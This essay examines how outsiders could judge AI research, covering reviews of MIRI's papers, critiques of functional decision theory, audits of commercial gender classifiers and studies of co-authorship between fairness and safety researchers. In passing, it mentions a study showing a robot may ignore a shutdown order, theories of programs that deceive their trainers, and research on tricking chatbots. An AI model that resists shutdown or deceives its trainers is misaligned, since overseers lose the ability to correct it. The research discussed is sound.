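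The reviewer who knew the earlier papers also found several gaps in the proof of a lemma, an intermediate result that the main theorem depends on. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote clarifications, which the authors added to the arXiv version.

This reviewer had also asked why the authors did not use a simple standard method, which gives more weight to advisers with better records. Soares answered that the paper contained an example in which that method fails. In the example, one toss of a fair coin settles a long run of answers. After a run of heads, the standard method gives so much credit to an adviser who always predicts heads that it expects the next toss to be heads too. If Soares was right, the most careful reviewer in the set had missed part of the argument.

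Open Philanthropy had also asked Soares to predict the reviews before it received them. The table gives his predictions for the outside reviewers.

| Paper | Soares's odds of "good", "meh" and "bad" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating software (HOL) | 10%, 65%, 25% | Very favourable (one reviewer) |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20%, 60%, 20% | No errors found, but little enthusiasm (two reviewers) |
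| Forecasting with delays | 8%, 57%, 35% | Mostly unfavourable, with gaps in the proof (two reviewers) |

He underrated the HOL paper. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the forecasting result incorrect. The reviewer did not call it incorrect, but concluded that the proof as written did not establish it.

The main disagreement was over whether the research was useful, which checking the proofs could not settle. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to very powerful AI within two decades. Soares replied that he did not expect such AI to run on formal logic either, but that logic was the simplest setting in which to study how a reasoner should cope with too little computing time. He was also more pessimistic than the advisers about making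 an AI safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

The advisers were not neutral, since their own agenda, published a few months earlier, proposed working on existing machine learning systems. But an outside reader could see who they were, allow for that, and compare the criticism with Soares's reply.

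### From reviews to a committee's vote

Open Philanthropy was highly critical of the MIRI work it reviewed, estimating that a clever graduate student with no supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. It thought it might have misjudged research that few people understood. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and its unusual way of thinking added variety to a small field. MIRI's staff had also given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them. It chose the amount partly to show that it valued MIRI but did not want to meet all of MIRI's needs. A donor who had heard only about the grant could easily have mistaken it for an endorsement of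 the research.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another 3.75 million dollars over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very favourable review of logical induction, by then a public paper. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the organisation now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

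Outsiders could read the paper on logical induction but not the review of it. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, so they had to trust that the reviewer was eminent and had reasoned well. They had better evidence in 2016, when they could read nine reviews and a reply, even though that year's grant was much smaller.

Open Philanthropy next gave MIRI general support in February 2019. About three months earlier, MIRI had announced that it would keep most of its results private, partly because it feared helping people build dangerous AI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019. Open Philanthropy's view of the arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little, and a committee had set the amount.

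Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read material that organisations had submitted, discussed it, and each divided a fixed budget among the organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged their allocations. It tried this approach because it struggled to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it properly. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

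Open Philanthropy used the same process for a later grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. Committee members may have known a good deal about MIRI's private work, but neither announcement mentions a technical review of it. The grants had grown about fifteenfold since 2016, while the public evidence about the research behind them had shrunk to a few sentences. Open Philanthropy itself had warned against treating the grants as proof of the work's quality.

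### A referee explains a rejection

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was one of MIRI's main subjects. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares posted "Functional Decision Theory" on arXiv and also submitted it to a philosophy journal. Suppose a highly reliable predictor shows a woman two transparent boxes. The left box holds 1,000 dollars. The right box holds a million dollars if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. She sees the million dollars in the right box.

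According to causal decision theory, a leading view among philosophers, she should consider only what her choice can cause. The money is already in the boxes, so she gets an extra 1,000 dollars by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares ask her to consider what would change if her decision procedure gave a different result. The predictor relied on a model of that procedure. If the procedure led her to take both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the right box empty. On their view, she should therefore take only the right box.

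If the predictor is correct 99 per cent of the time, people who always take only the right box receive $990,000 on average, and people who always take both receive $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difference as strong evidence for their theory. Their opponents answer that anyone already looking at a full box still does better by taking both.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, was one of the journal's referees and recommended that the authors resubmit after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. At the end of 2018 Schwarz published much of his report on his blog, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He did not normally publish his reports, but Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why philosophers had paid their theory so little attention.

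Schwarz thought functional decision theory was wrong, and gave blackmail as an example. A man can prevent his ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The theory tells him to refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict a refusal would probably have left him alone. Schwarz considered this absurd, since the man is already facing the threat, but conceded that neither side could prove its judgement to the other from neutral premises. Some readers objected that a man who followed the theory would never face the threat. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer predicted reliably but not perfectly, so such a man could still be threatened.

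He did not reject papers for being wrong in this way. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers," he wrote. A publishable paper had to make a significant point, explain it clearly, place it correctly among earlier work and support it with coherent arguments. He thought that "Functional Decision Theory" met only the requirement of significance. His complaints included the following:

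- Yudkowsky and Soares stated the theory in two ways that can conflict. Sometimes they asked what would happen if a person performed an act, and sometimes what would happen if the theory recommended it.
- They required people to imagine that a mathematical procedure gave a result it does not give, but did not explain how. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so the right box would contain a million dollars, nothing and a round square.
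- They did not mention similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.
- They claimed that they could easily adapt a well-known theorem supporting causal decision theory, and Schwarz doubted it.

Poor presentation and error can be hard to tell apart. The authors could have added the missing references in an afternoon, but the second complaint was about a missing part of the theory, which they described as an open problem. A clearer draft would have made that gap easier to see but would not have filled it.

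Schwarz thought the editors had rejected the paper mainly because it lacked clarity and accuracy, not because its authors were outsiders, and that it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions. This is one referee's account, and the editors did not give their own. Still, readers learned more than they usually do about a rejection, and they could compare his complaints with the paper on arXiv.

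### The debate after the rejection

In September 2019 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. He said that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was not much of a decision theorist. He wrote the critique because the theory's supporters took it very seriously, academic specialists did not, and the two groups had hardly discussed it in public.

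His main example also has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn a man to death if he takes it. The right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted he would take the right one, and she left a note explaining this. The man is the last person in the universe, so his choice cannot affect his reputation. Under functional decision theory, he should take the left box, because people disposed to take it nearly always find it empty and save the 100 dollars.

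The theory recommends the left box because a disposition to take it kills only one person in 10^24, while a disposition to take the right box costs everyone 100 dollars. The right box is the better policy only for someone who values his life at more than 10^26 dollars. MacAskill thought this showed that the theory addressed the wrong question. He proposed as a basic principle that a person who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one, and this man knows that the left box will kill him.

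MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would leave it out. The two machines calculate the same thing if the sign means "positive" abroad, and different things if it means "negative". Functional decision theory's advice depends on whether the predictor ran the same procedure as the person choosing, so it would depend on an arbitrary reading of symbols.

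Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments that the name "functional decision theory" was meant to cover a family of theories and that some of the vagueness was deliberate. He defended a more precise member of the family, which judges a policy by the probabilities that held before the person saw anything. By that standard, the best policy is to take the left box. Demski thought the standard fair because the story gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. He added that rival theories also face problems about procedures, which they usually don't address. Another commenter familiar with such theories accepted that a version of the bomb argument works when the person choosing is a human rather than an AI.

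The exchange gave outsiders the arguments on both sides, most with names attached. The readers' votes were less helpful. In June 2026 someone posted an essay called "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong" on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. It scored 7 on the first site and minus 13 on the second. The text was the same, so an outsider could learn more from the scores about the readers than about the essay.

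Meanwhile a related paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", had passed conventional refereeing. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and mentioned that philosophers had once voted the journal the second best in their subject. The paper (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory as an answer to problems that trouble both causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about the world.

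The title refers to an old puzzle. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city the man chooses, he has reason to think Death is in it, so the other looks safer. He may never settle on a choice if he follows causal decision theory, but under functional decision theory he accepts that Death will foresee any decision he reaches, and he saves the cost of the journey.

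Benjamin Levinstein was an academic philosopher, and he and Soares had revised the paper since first presenting it at a workshop in 2017. The acceptance shows that a leading journal was willing to publish the theory. The referees' reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the referees believed the theory or shared Schwarz's doubts and still considered the paper good enough. MacAskill read a revised version before he wrote his critique, and it did not change his mind.

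Philosophers were still arguing about functional decision theory in 2026. *When to take one box, when to take two*, a preprint from that August, calls it an interesting alternative to the older theories, but describes a realistic version of the box puzzle in which the theory's followers would end up poorer than others. If theories are judged by how rich their followers get, this case counts against functional decision theory, just as other cases count against causal decision theory.

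### Two audits and Amazon's objections

Joy Buolamwini and her colleagues made claims that were easier to test. They audited programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. For "Gender Shades" (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Most parliamentary portraits are well lit and show the person facing the camera, which makes gender easier to guess. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each person as male or female and sorted them by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type. They then ran the photographs through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

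Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs again in August 2018 for "Actionable Auditing", and added programs from Amazon and Kairos.

| Program and year of test | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
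| Face++, 2018 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

An overall average would have hidden most of these differences. In 2017 Microsoft's program classified 94 per cent of the faces correctly, but it did much worse on the group in the first column. The gaps are too large to be due to chance. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on Amazon's 31.4 per cent is about five or six percentage points.

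Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw. This let the companies reply and begin repairs. IBM tested a new version of its system on its own photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later measured 17 per cent, using different photographs and probably different settings. IBM may have reported its result honestly, but the difference shows why outsiders should not rely on a company's own test.

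Amazon also had warning. Buolamwini wrote to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about early results in June 2018, and "Actionable Auditing" appeared the following January at the refereed AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Amazon was then selling its program, Rekognition, to police forces. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud computing business, answered on the company's blog within days of the first press reports. He made four main objections:

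- Guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, which is what police use the program for.
- The auditors had tested an old version, and Amazon had released a better one in November.
- Amazon advised police to accept a match only when the program reported at least 99 per cent confidence, and the auditors had not applied any such minimum.
- Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

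In the spring of 2019 a group of AI researchers published an open letter in reply, which dozens eventually signed. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anima Anandkumar, who had worked at Amazon and had criticised OpenAI over GPT-2 a few weeks earlier. The signers argued that guessing gender and identifying people rely on closely related methods, so a failure in one suggests the other may fail too. They also noted that no law required police to follow Amazon's advice, and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police.

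Reporters had already weakened the third objection. In January a sheriff's office in Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told the technology site Gizmodo that it did not use a minimum confidence level. The second objection was fair but did little to discredit the audit. Amazon's customers had been using the old version when Raji and Buolamwini tested it, and nobody outside the company could test that version again. Amazon published only a summary of its own test, so outsiders could not examine the photographs or see results for darker-skinned women.

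### What refereeing settled

The referees' approval gave readers reason to believe that the auditors had used a reasonable method and reported what they found, but it could not settle most of what Amazon disputed. Conference referees judge a paper before the company has published its objections, and they cannot know how a sheriff's office sets up its software or what the next version will do. Their approval also did not confirm any explanation for the gap. Researchers at IBM found in 2018 that skin colour alone had little effect on one gender classifier, and suggested that features such as the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered more. If so, "Gender Shades" measured a real failure, but skin colour was an incomplete explanation for it.

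In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that sets technical standards, addressed the question about identification more directly by reporting tests of 189 programs from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some showed much smaller differences. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the results supported the open letter's general argument but did not settle the dispute over Amazon's product. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of the program for a year without saying that the auditors had been right.

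### Who vouched for the work

| Work | Who vouched for it, or criticised it | What an outsider could read |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's papers, 2016 | Open Philanthropy's reviewers and advisers | The papers, nine unsigned reviews and Soares's reply |
| Logical induction, 2017 | One unnamed machine learning researcher | The paper, but not the review |
| MIRI's private research, 2019–2020 | A funder's committee | The amounts and a short explanation |
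| "Functional Decision Theory" | Two named philosophers, both critical | The paper, the critiques and the replies |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | Journal referees | The paper, but not the reports |
| "Gender Shades" and "Actionable Auditing" | Conference referees and, for the second, the signatories of an open letter | The papers, Amazon's objections and the letter |

A funder has money at stake, which gives it a reason to be careful, but a grant can reflect many things besides the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation was valuable because it separated its view of the research from its other reasons. Referees usually have less at stake in the result, and readers see only their verdict, which limits the credibility it adds. Schwarz's report was more useful to a stranger than an ordinary acceptance because he signed it, explained his objections, and admitted which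 were only differences of judgement.

The long list of signatures on the letter to Amazon is weaker evidence than it looks, because few of the signatories are likely to have rerun the audit and some had campaigned on the subject. They were using their reputations to support an argument about how the results applied to police work. Readers could see the names and judge how much the signatories knew about facial analysis.

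Newspapers reported the audits to people who would never read a conference paper, though reporters did not recalculate the error rates. They helped the work's credibility most when they asked questions that referees could not, as Gizmodo did in Oregon. The press played a much smaller part in the two MIRI cases, where nearly everyone who judged the work belonged to a small circle of researchers, philosophers and donors.

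Amazon's response may be the best evidence that Raji and Buolamwini's audit was sound. The company had skilled staff, a commercial reason to find mistakes and full access to its own program. Wood objected to the version, the settings and the relevance of the test, but he did not show that the audit had miscounted. Schwarz and MacAskill scrutinized functional decision theory in a similar way, with less at stake, and found gaps that its defenders partly conceded. Outside critics could not examine the research that MIRI kept private.

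## Whether the two groups read and cited each other

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers were well placed to judge each other's work. Both studied programs that do well by their designers' own measure and still cause harm, and neither group shared the other's assumptions. It is hard to establish how often they did so, because reading leaves no record. A researcher can follow another field for years without citing it, or cite a paper after reading only the abstract. It helps to ask separately whether researchers could find the other group's work, whether they cited it, and whether people from the two groups wrote papers together.

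### How an outlet affects contact

Suppose that in 2018 a law professor is studying the problem that Barocas and Selbst described, a hiring program that learns from prejudiced managers' ratings. Safety researchers had written about the same problem in general terms, as a badly specified objective. The professor would probably have started in a legal database such as Westlaw, which covers law reviews and court decisions but not arXiv. Google Scholar does cover arXiv, and she could have found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" there if she had searched for words like "reward" and "objective" instead of "discrimination" and "employment". She would have found few forum posts there. A safety researcher looking for real examples of bad objectives could have downloaded "Big Data's Disparate Impact" for free from SSRN, but might not have found it because its title and abstract use the language of employment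 law.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and confirmed that their vocabularies differ. Words such as "disparity", "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in papers on ethics, and words for catastrophic risks, technical bugs and backdoor attacks almost only in papers on safety. Even when the fields studied the same subject, they often used different names for it. Ethics researchers wanted explanations of automated decisions that the people affected could act on, while safety researchers developed "mechanistic interpretability", which traces how the internal parts of a model produce its output. A search using one field's terms would miss much of the other's literature.

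Whether authors cite a paper they have found depends partly on where they publish. Law reviews expect hundreds of footnotes, while the first FAT* counted references towards its ten-page limit, so every citation left less room for the argument. Forum authors usually link to a source in the text, and citation databases do not normally count those links. Citation counts also don't show what an author thought of the work cited. *What holds AI safety together?*, the 2026 study of 200 safety papers, relied on joint authorship partly because its two authors considered the attitude behind a citation much more ambiguous than the attitude behind co-authorship.

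The large machine learning conferences gave fairness and safety researchers some chances to meet, which people usually have to do before they write together. At NIPS in December 2017, Kate Crawford of AI Now gave a keynote lecture on bias, Paul Christiano and his colleagues presented their work on learning from human preferences, and other safety researchers ran a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". One person could have attended all three, but a lawyer or a sociologist would have had little reason to go to the conference.

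### The Alignment Newsletter

The best record of what safety researchers were reading is the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, Rohin Shah created it in 2018 while a doctoral student at Berkeley. Each issue summarised new papers and posts and gave Shah's opinion of them, and he kept every entry in a public spreadsheet. He emailed the newsletter and also posted it on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and Twitter, so one summary of a fairness paper could reach readers in all of these places.

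Shah covered some fairness research in his newsletter, under the heading "Near-term concerns". In one of the papers, "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", Lydia Liu and colleagues in his department studied a bank that lends to more people from a disadvantaged group in order to meet a fairness rule. If too many of the new borrowers default, their credit scores fall and the group ends up worse off. Shah thought this resembled the alignment problem, because the bank was pursuing a measure of fairness as a proxy for its goal of helping the group. But the heading separated such papers from the alignment research that filled most of each issue.

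In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah counted 889 subscribers a year after the first issue. He estimated that the field had only 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers, so most of his readers came from outside it. He looked up 25 of them at random to learn who they were.

| Subscribers in the sample | Number |
|---|---|
| People in the community concerned with human extinction and similar risks | 4 |
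| AI researchers sympathetic to that concern | 2 |
| Other people interested in AI and such risks | 3 |
| Students | 3 |
| People involved with AI start-ups | 2 |
| Researchers with no obvious public interest in such risks | 6 |
| People he could not easily identify | 5 |

Any fairness researchers in the sample of 25 subscribers were most likely among the six researchers with no obvious interest in extreme risks, but Shah did not record what those six worked on. The sample is also too small to say much about the other 864 subscribers. Shah was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter useful, because he mostly wrote for technical safety researchers and did not explain their jargon. He received a comment on its content only about once every three or four weeks, so he had little chance of learning how any fairness researchers reacted.

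The newsletter's coverage depended on what Shah was following. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long survey of the field's public work, he warned that he had barely touched on several relevant areas because he had not kept up with them. His examples, all technical, were interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a program) and assured autonomy. He did not include fairness, though the list was not meant to be complete.

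### Reference lists

Dario Amodei and his co-authors knew the fairness literature when they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but focused on accidents. Near the end, it listed fairness as a related problem and gave about half a dozen references, including "Fairness Through Awareness", a 2012 paper in which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined fairness as treating similar people similarly.

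Two other central safety papers, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" and "Risks from Learned Optimization", cite no research on algorithmic fairness. Fairness researchers likewise did not cite the safety literature in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (Barocas and Selbst), "Gender Shades" (Buolamwini and Gebru), or the proof about risk scores by Kleinberg and his colleagues.

These gaps in citation are weak evidence that the groups didn't know each other's work. A theory of programs that deceive their trainers has little relevance to a paper on the error rates of face-reading software, and Barocas and Selbst's article reached print in the same month that "Concrete Problems" appeared on arXiv. The Laufer study of the fairness conference doesn't help either, because it mapped only citations between the conference's own papers. Cases where one group needed something the other had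 are more informative, such as OpenAI's use of the FAT* model card format for GPT-2.

### Shared venues, 2018 and 2019

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) was the conference most likely to bring the two groups together. It first met in New Orleans in early February 2018, alongside the annual meeting of AAAI, a large association of AI researchers, and invited philosophers, lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. Its invited speakers included the labour economist Richard Freeman, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, and Iyad Rahwan, whose survey on the ethics of self-driving cars appeared in *Nature* that year.

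Both groups presented papers. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google studied a program that flags abusive comments online. It gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high scores for abuse, because the word "gay" had appeared so often in the abusive comments it learned from. They reduced the problem by adding ordinary comments that used the same words to the training data. Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, examined a proposal from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley for robots that accept being switched off because they are unsure what people want. Carey showed that if the designers describe that uncertainty wrongly, the robot may ignore the order to shut down. Both papers concern programs whose designers wrongly specified what they wanted.

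AIES again included papers on both fairness and AI safety in 2019, its second year. dblp, a public index of computer science publications, lists several fairness papers from that meeting, including "Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning" and one on a method for finding hidden bias in image data. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Berkeley centre, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, presented "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" there. They compared an AI system's objective with a contract that cannot cover every situation, and asked how the law fills such gaps. McKane Andrus, a co-author of another alignment paper at the meeting, later published a paper at FAccT on the difficulty of collecting demographic data for fairness tests.

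It was hard to attend both AIES and the fairness conference, FAT*, in 2019. AIES met in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January, and FAT* opened in Atlanta on 29 January, so a speaker could have reached Atlanta in time only by flying overnight. Few people had the money or energy for both, and those who had to choose presumably went to the meeting where they already knew more people.

DeepMind employed both fairness and safety researchers, and two of them, Jan Leike and Silvia Chiappa, taught a tutorial together at ICML in June 2019 (Leike and Chiappa 2019). Leike, a safety researcher, began with robustness, meaning how a program behaves on unusual or hostile inputs. He described ways to find rare failures and to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the output. Chiappa then taught a part called "Specification: Fairness", which covered lending, hiring, advertising and criminal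 risk scores. They treated fairness as a specification problem, like other cases where a designer has to state exactly what a program should do.

In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (February 2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked social scientists to help test debate between AI systems. The systems of the time could not argue well enough, so people would take every role. Two experts would debate a question, one defending a wrong answer, and someone without their expertise would judge. Researchers could then measure how often the judge was right and improve the rules before any AI took part.

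Irving and Askell asked for people who could run careful experiments on human reasoning, mainly psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists. The social scientists drawn to FAT* were more likely to ask who had built a system and whom it served. Irving and Askell used "bias" chiefly to mean a flaw in a judge's reasoning that might let a dishonest debater win, while fairness researchers usually meant a pattern of worse treatment for a group. OpenAI did invite social scientists to take part, but in work on a question that safety researchers had already chosen.

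### Calls for attention and calls for cooperation

Some writers knew the other group's concerns well and thought those concerns received too much attention. In October 2016 Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems that hospitals, courts and employers already used. They asked for studies of how such systems affect people at every stage, from design to daily use. They objected to the field's priorities, so knowing more about safety research might not have changed their minds.

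Other writers wanted the two groups to cooperate. In a journal article that appeared online in 2017, Seth Baum, who ran a small institute on global catastrophic risks, described a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who want it to benefit society. In his view, presentists and futurists both belonged to the second group. He advised futurists to talk mostly about present-day AI, since officials and AI researchers were more interested in it.

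Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar case in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. They called the split between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake, and argued that the two were connected, partly because the rules and habits people adopt for today's systems will shape how they handle later ones. A year later, at AIES 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves. "Near-term" and "long-term" run together four different questions:

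- whether a problem involves present or much more advanced AI;
- whether its effects come soon or last for a long time;
- how certain researchers are about it;
- how extreme the harm could be.

Someone can therefore be interested in the lasting effects of present-day systems, a subject that neither label describes.

The writers who called for cooperation mostly worked at or near institutes that studied long-term risks. They published in journals and at a refereed conference, where university researchers would see their work, though posting on LessWrong would have been quicker. This doesn't show how many people on either side took their advice.

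### Who wrote with whom, 2020–2025

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship across a much larger body of work. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on AI in general, five on language processing, and AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure machine learning. A search for 216 keywords narrowed these to 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to select the papers that were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442. Based on keywords, they labelled 2,874 of these as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all the papers that author had written.

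The analysis of authors covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Among them, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same group. Such a tendency to work with one's own kind is called homophily, and the figure means little without knowing what chance would produce. If a share *p* of authors belongs to one group and the rest to the other, and authors pair up at random, the share of pairs within a group is

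*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The study has 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors, so the share of safety authors, *p*, is 1,233 / 2,236, or about 0.551. If authors paired at random, 30.4 + 20.1 = 50.5 per cent of collaborations would be within a group and 49.5 per cent would be between groups. The observed shares were 83.1 per cent within a group and 16.9 per cent between groups, so collaborations between groups were about a third as common as chance would produce. This comparison depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If 90 per cent of authors worked on safety, random pairing would put 81 + 1 = 82 per cent of collaborations within a group, and an observed 83 per cent would show almost no preference for collaborating within one's own group.

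This calculation leaves out the 2,328 authors with mixed labels, who make up 51 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these authors, but their other results suggest that they did not treat them as a separate group. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within the group. Those figures are consistent with the overall 83.1 per cent if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 46.9 joined two safety authors, 36.2 joined two ethics authors and 16.9 joined one of each. These three types account for all 100 collaborations.

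Mixed authors cannot have been left out of the analysis, however. Purely safety authors have never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and purely ethics authors have never written one with a safety keyword, so any collaboration between the two groups must include at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side their papers leaned towards. Safety authors would then hold about 55 per cent of the places in all collaborations, and random pairing would still keep about 51 per cent of collaborations within a group, so the chance figure hardly changes.

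A more serious problem is that the labels come from the same papers that create the links. Two students who write two safety papers together, and nothing else, both count as safety authors, and their partnership counts as evidence that safety authors work with each other. Some homophily would therefore appear whatever the authors' attitudes. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which shows that it is not due to chance but does not remove this effect. The true separation is probably smaller than the gap between 50.5 and 83.1 suggests. They also did not repeat the test on two other neighbouring branches of AI research, where specialists also tend to work with other specialists.

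The abstract also states that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields, but in the results the 5 per cent refers to the authors with the most co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 per cent of those chains passed through someone in this group. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most chains in a research network run through its best-connected people, so the result shows little about safety and ethics in particular.

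The divide looks smaller when measured by the length of co-authorship chains. Co-authors are one step apart, and people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The ethics network was so scattered that the figure for ethics–ethics pairs was slightly lower still, at 15.0 per cent.

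The version of Roytburg and Miller's paper printed in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI links to their code and data, so other researchers can check how they treated mixed authors. They acknowledge that joint authorship measures social separation and can miss the exchange of ideas. Their sample has no law reviews, policy reports, preprints or forum posts, the outlets where the two communities differed most in the 2010s. Its "safety" papers include work on robustness and on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, by people who may never have read the Alignment Forum.

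### Who mentioned whom, 2018–2025

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain as well as who wrote them, which comes closer to measuring whether the two groups read each other. Their ethics set contains 1,775 papers, the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT from 2018 to July 2025. Their safety set contains 1,780 papers. They built it from an existing collection of refereed safety papers and added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much safety research never goes to a conference.

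A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and recorded whether it referred to the other field. The model also gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Few papers scored high on either scale.

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to the other field | 75% | 60% |
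| A reference, but little discussion or combination | 21% | 34% |
| Both fields' concerns side by side, with little discussion of the other field's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Direct discussion that combines the two ("critical bridging") | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Direct discussion that rejects the other field's framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Safety researchers mentioned ethics more often than ethics researchers mentioned safety, but most of their mentions were brief. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, some ethics researchers argued that fears about losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does, while others argued that attention to future catastrophes hides harms already happening. Crawford and Calo had made the same or similar complaints in 2016.

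Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged", and define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the differences between the fields. Their scoring records what papers contain, so it cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on bias in loan decisions gets the lowest scores if it never mentions AI safety, even if its authors read the Alignment Newsletter every week and had no reason to discuss the field.

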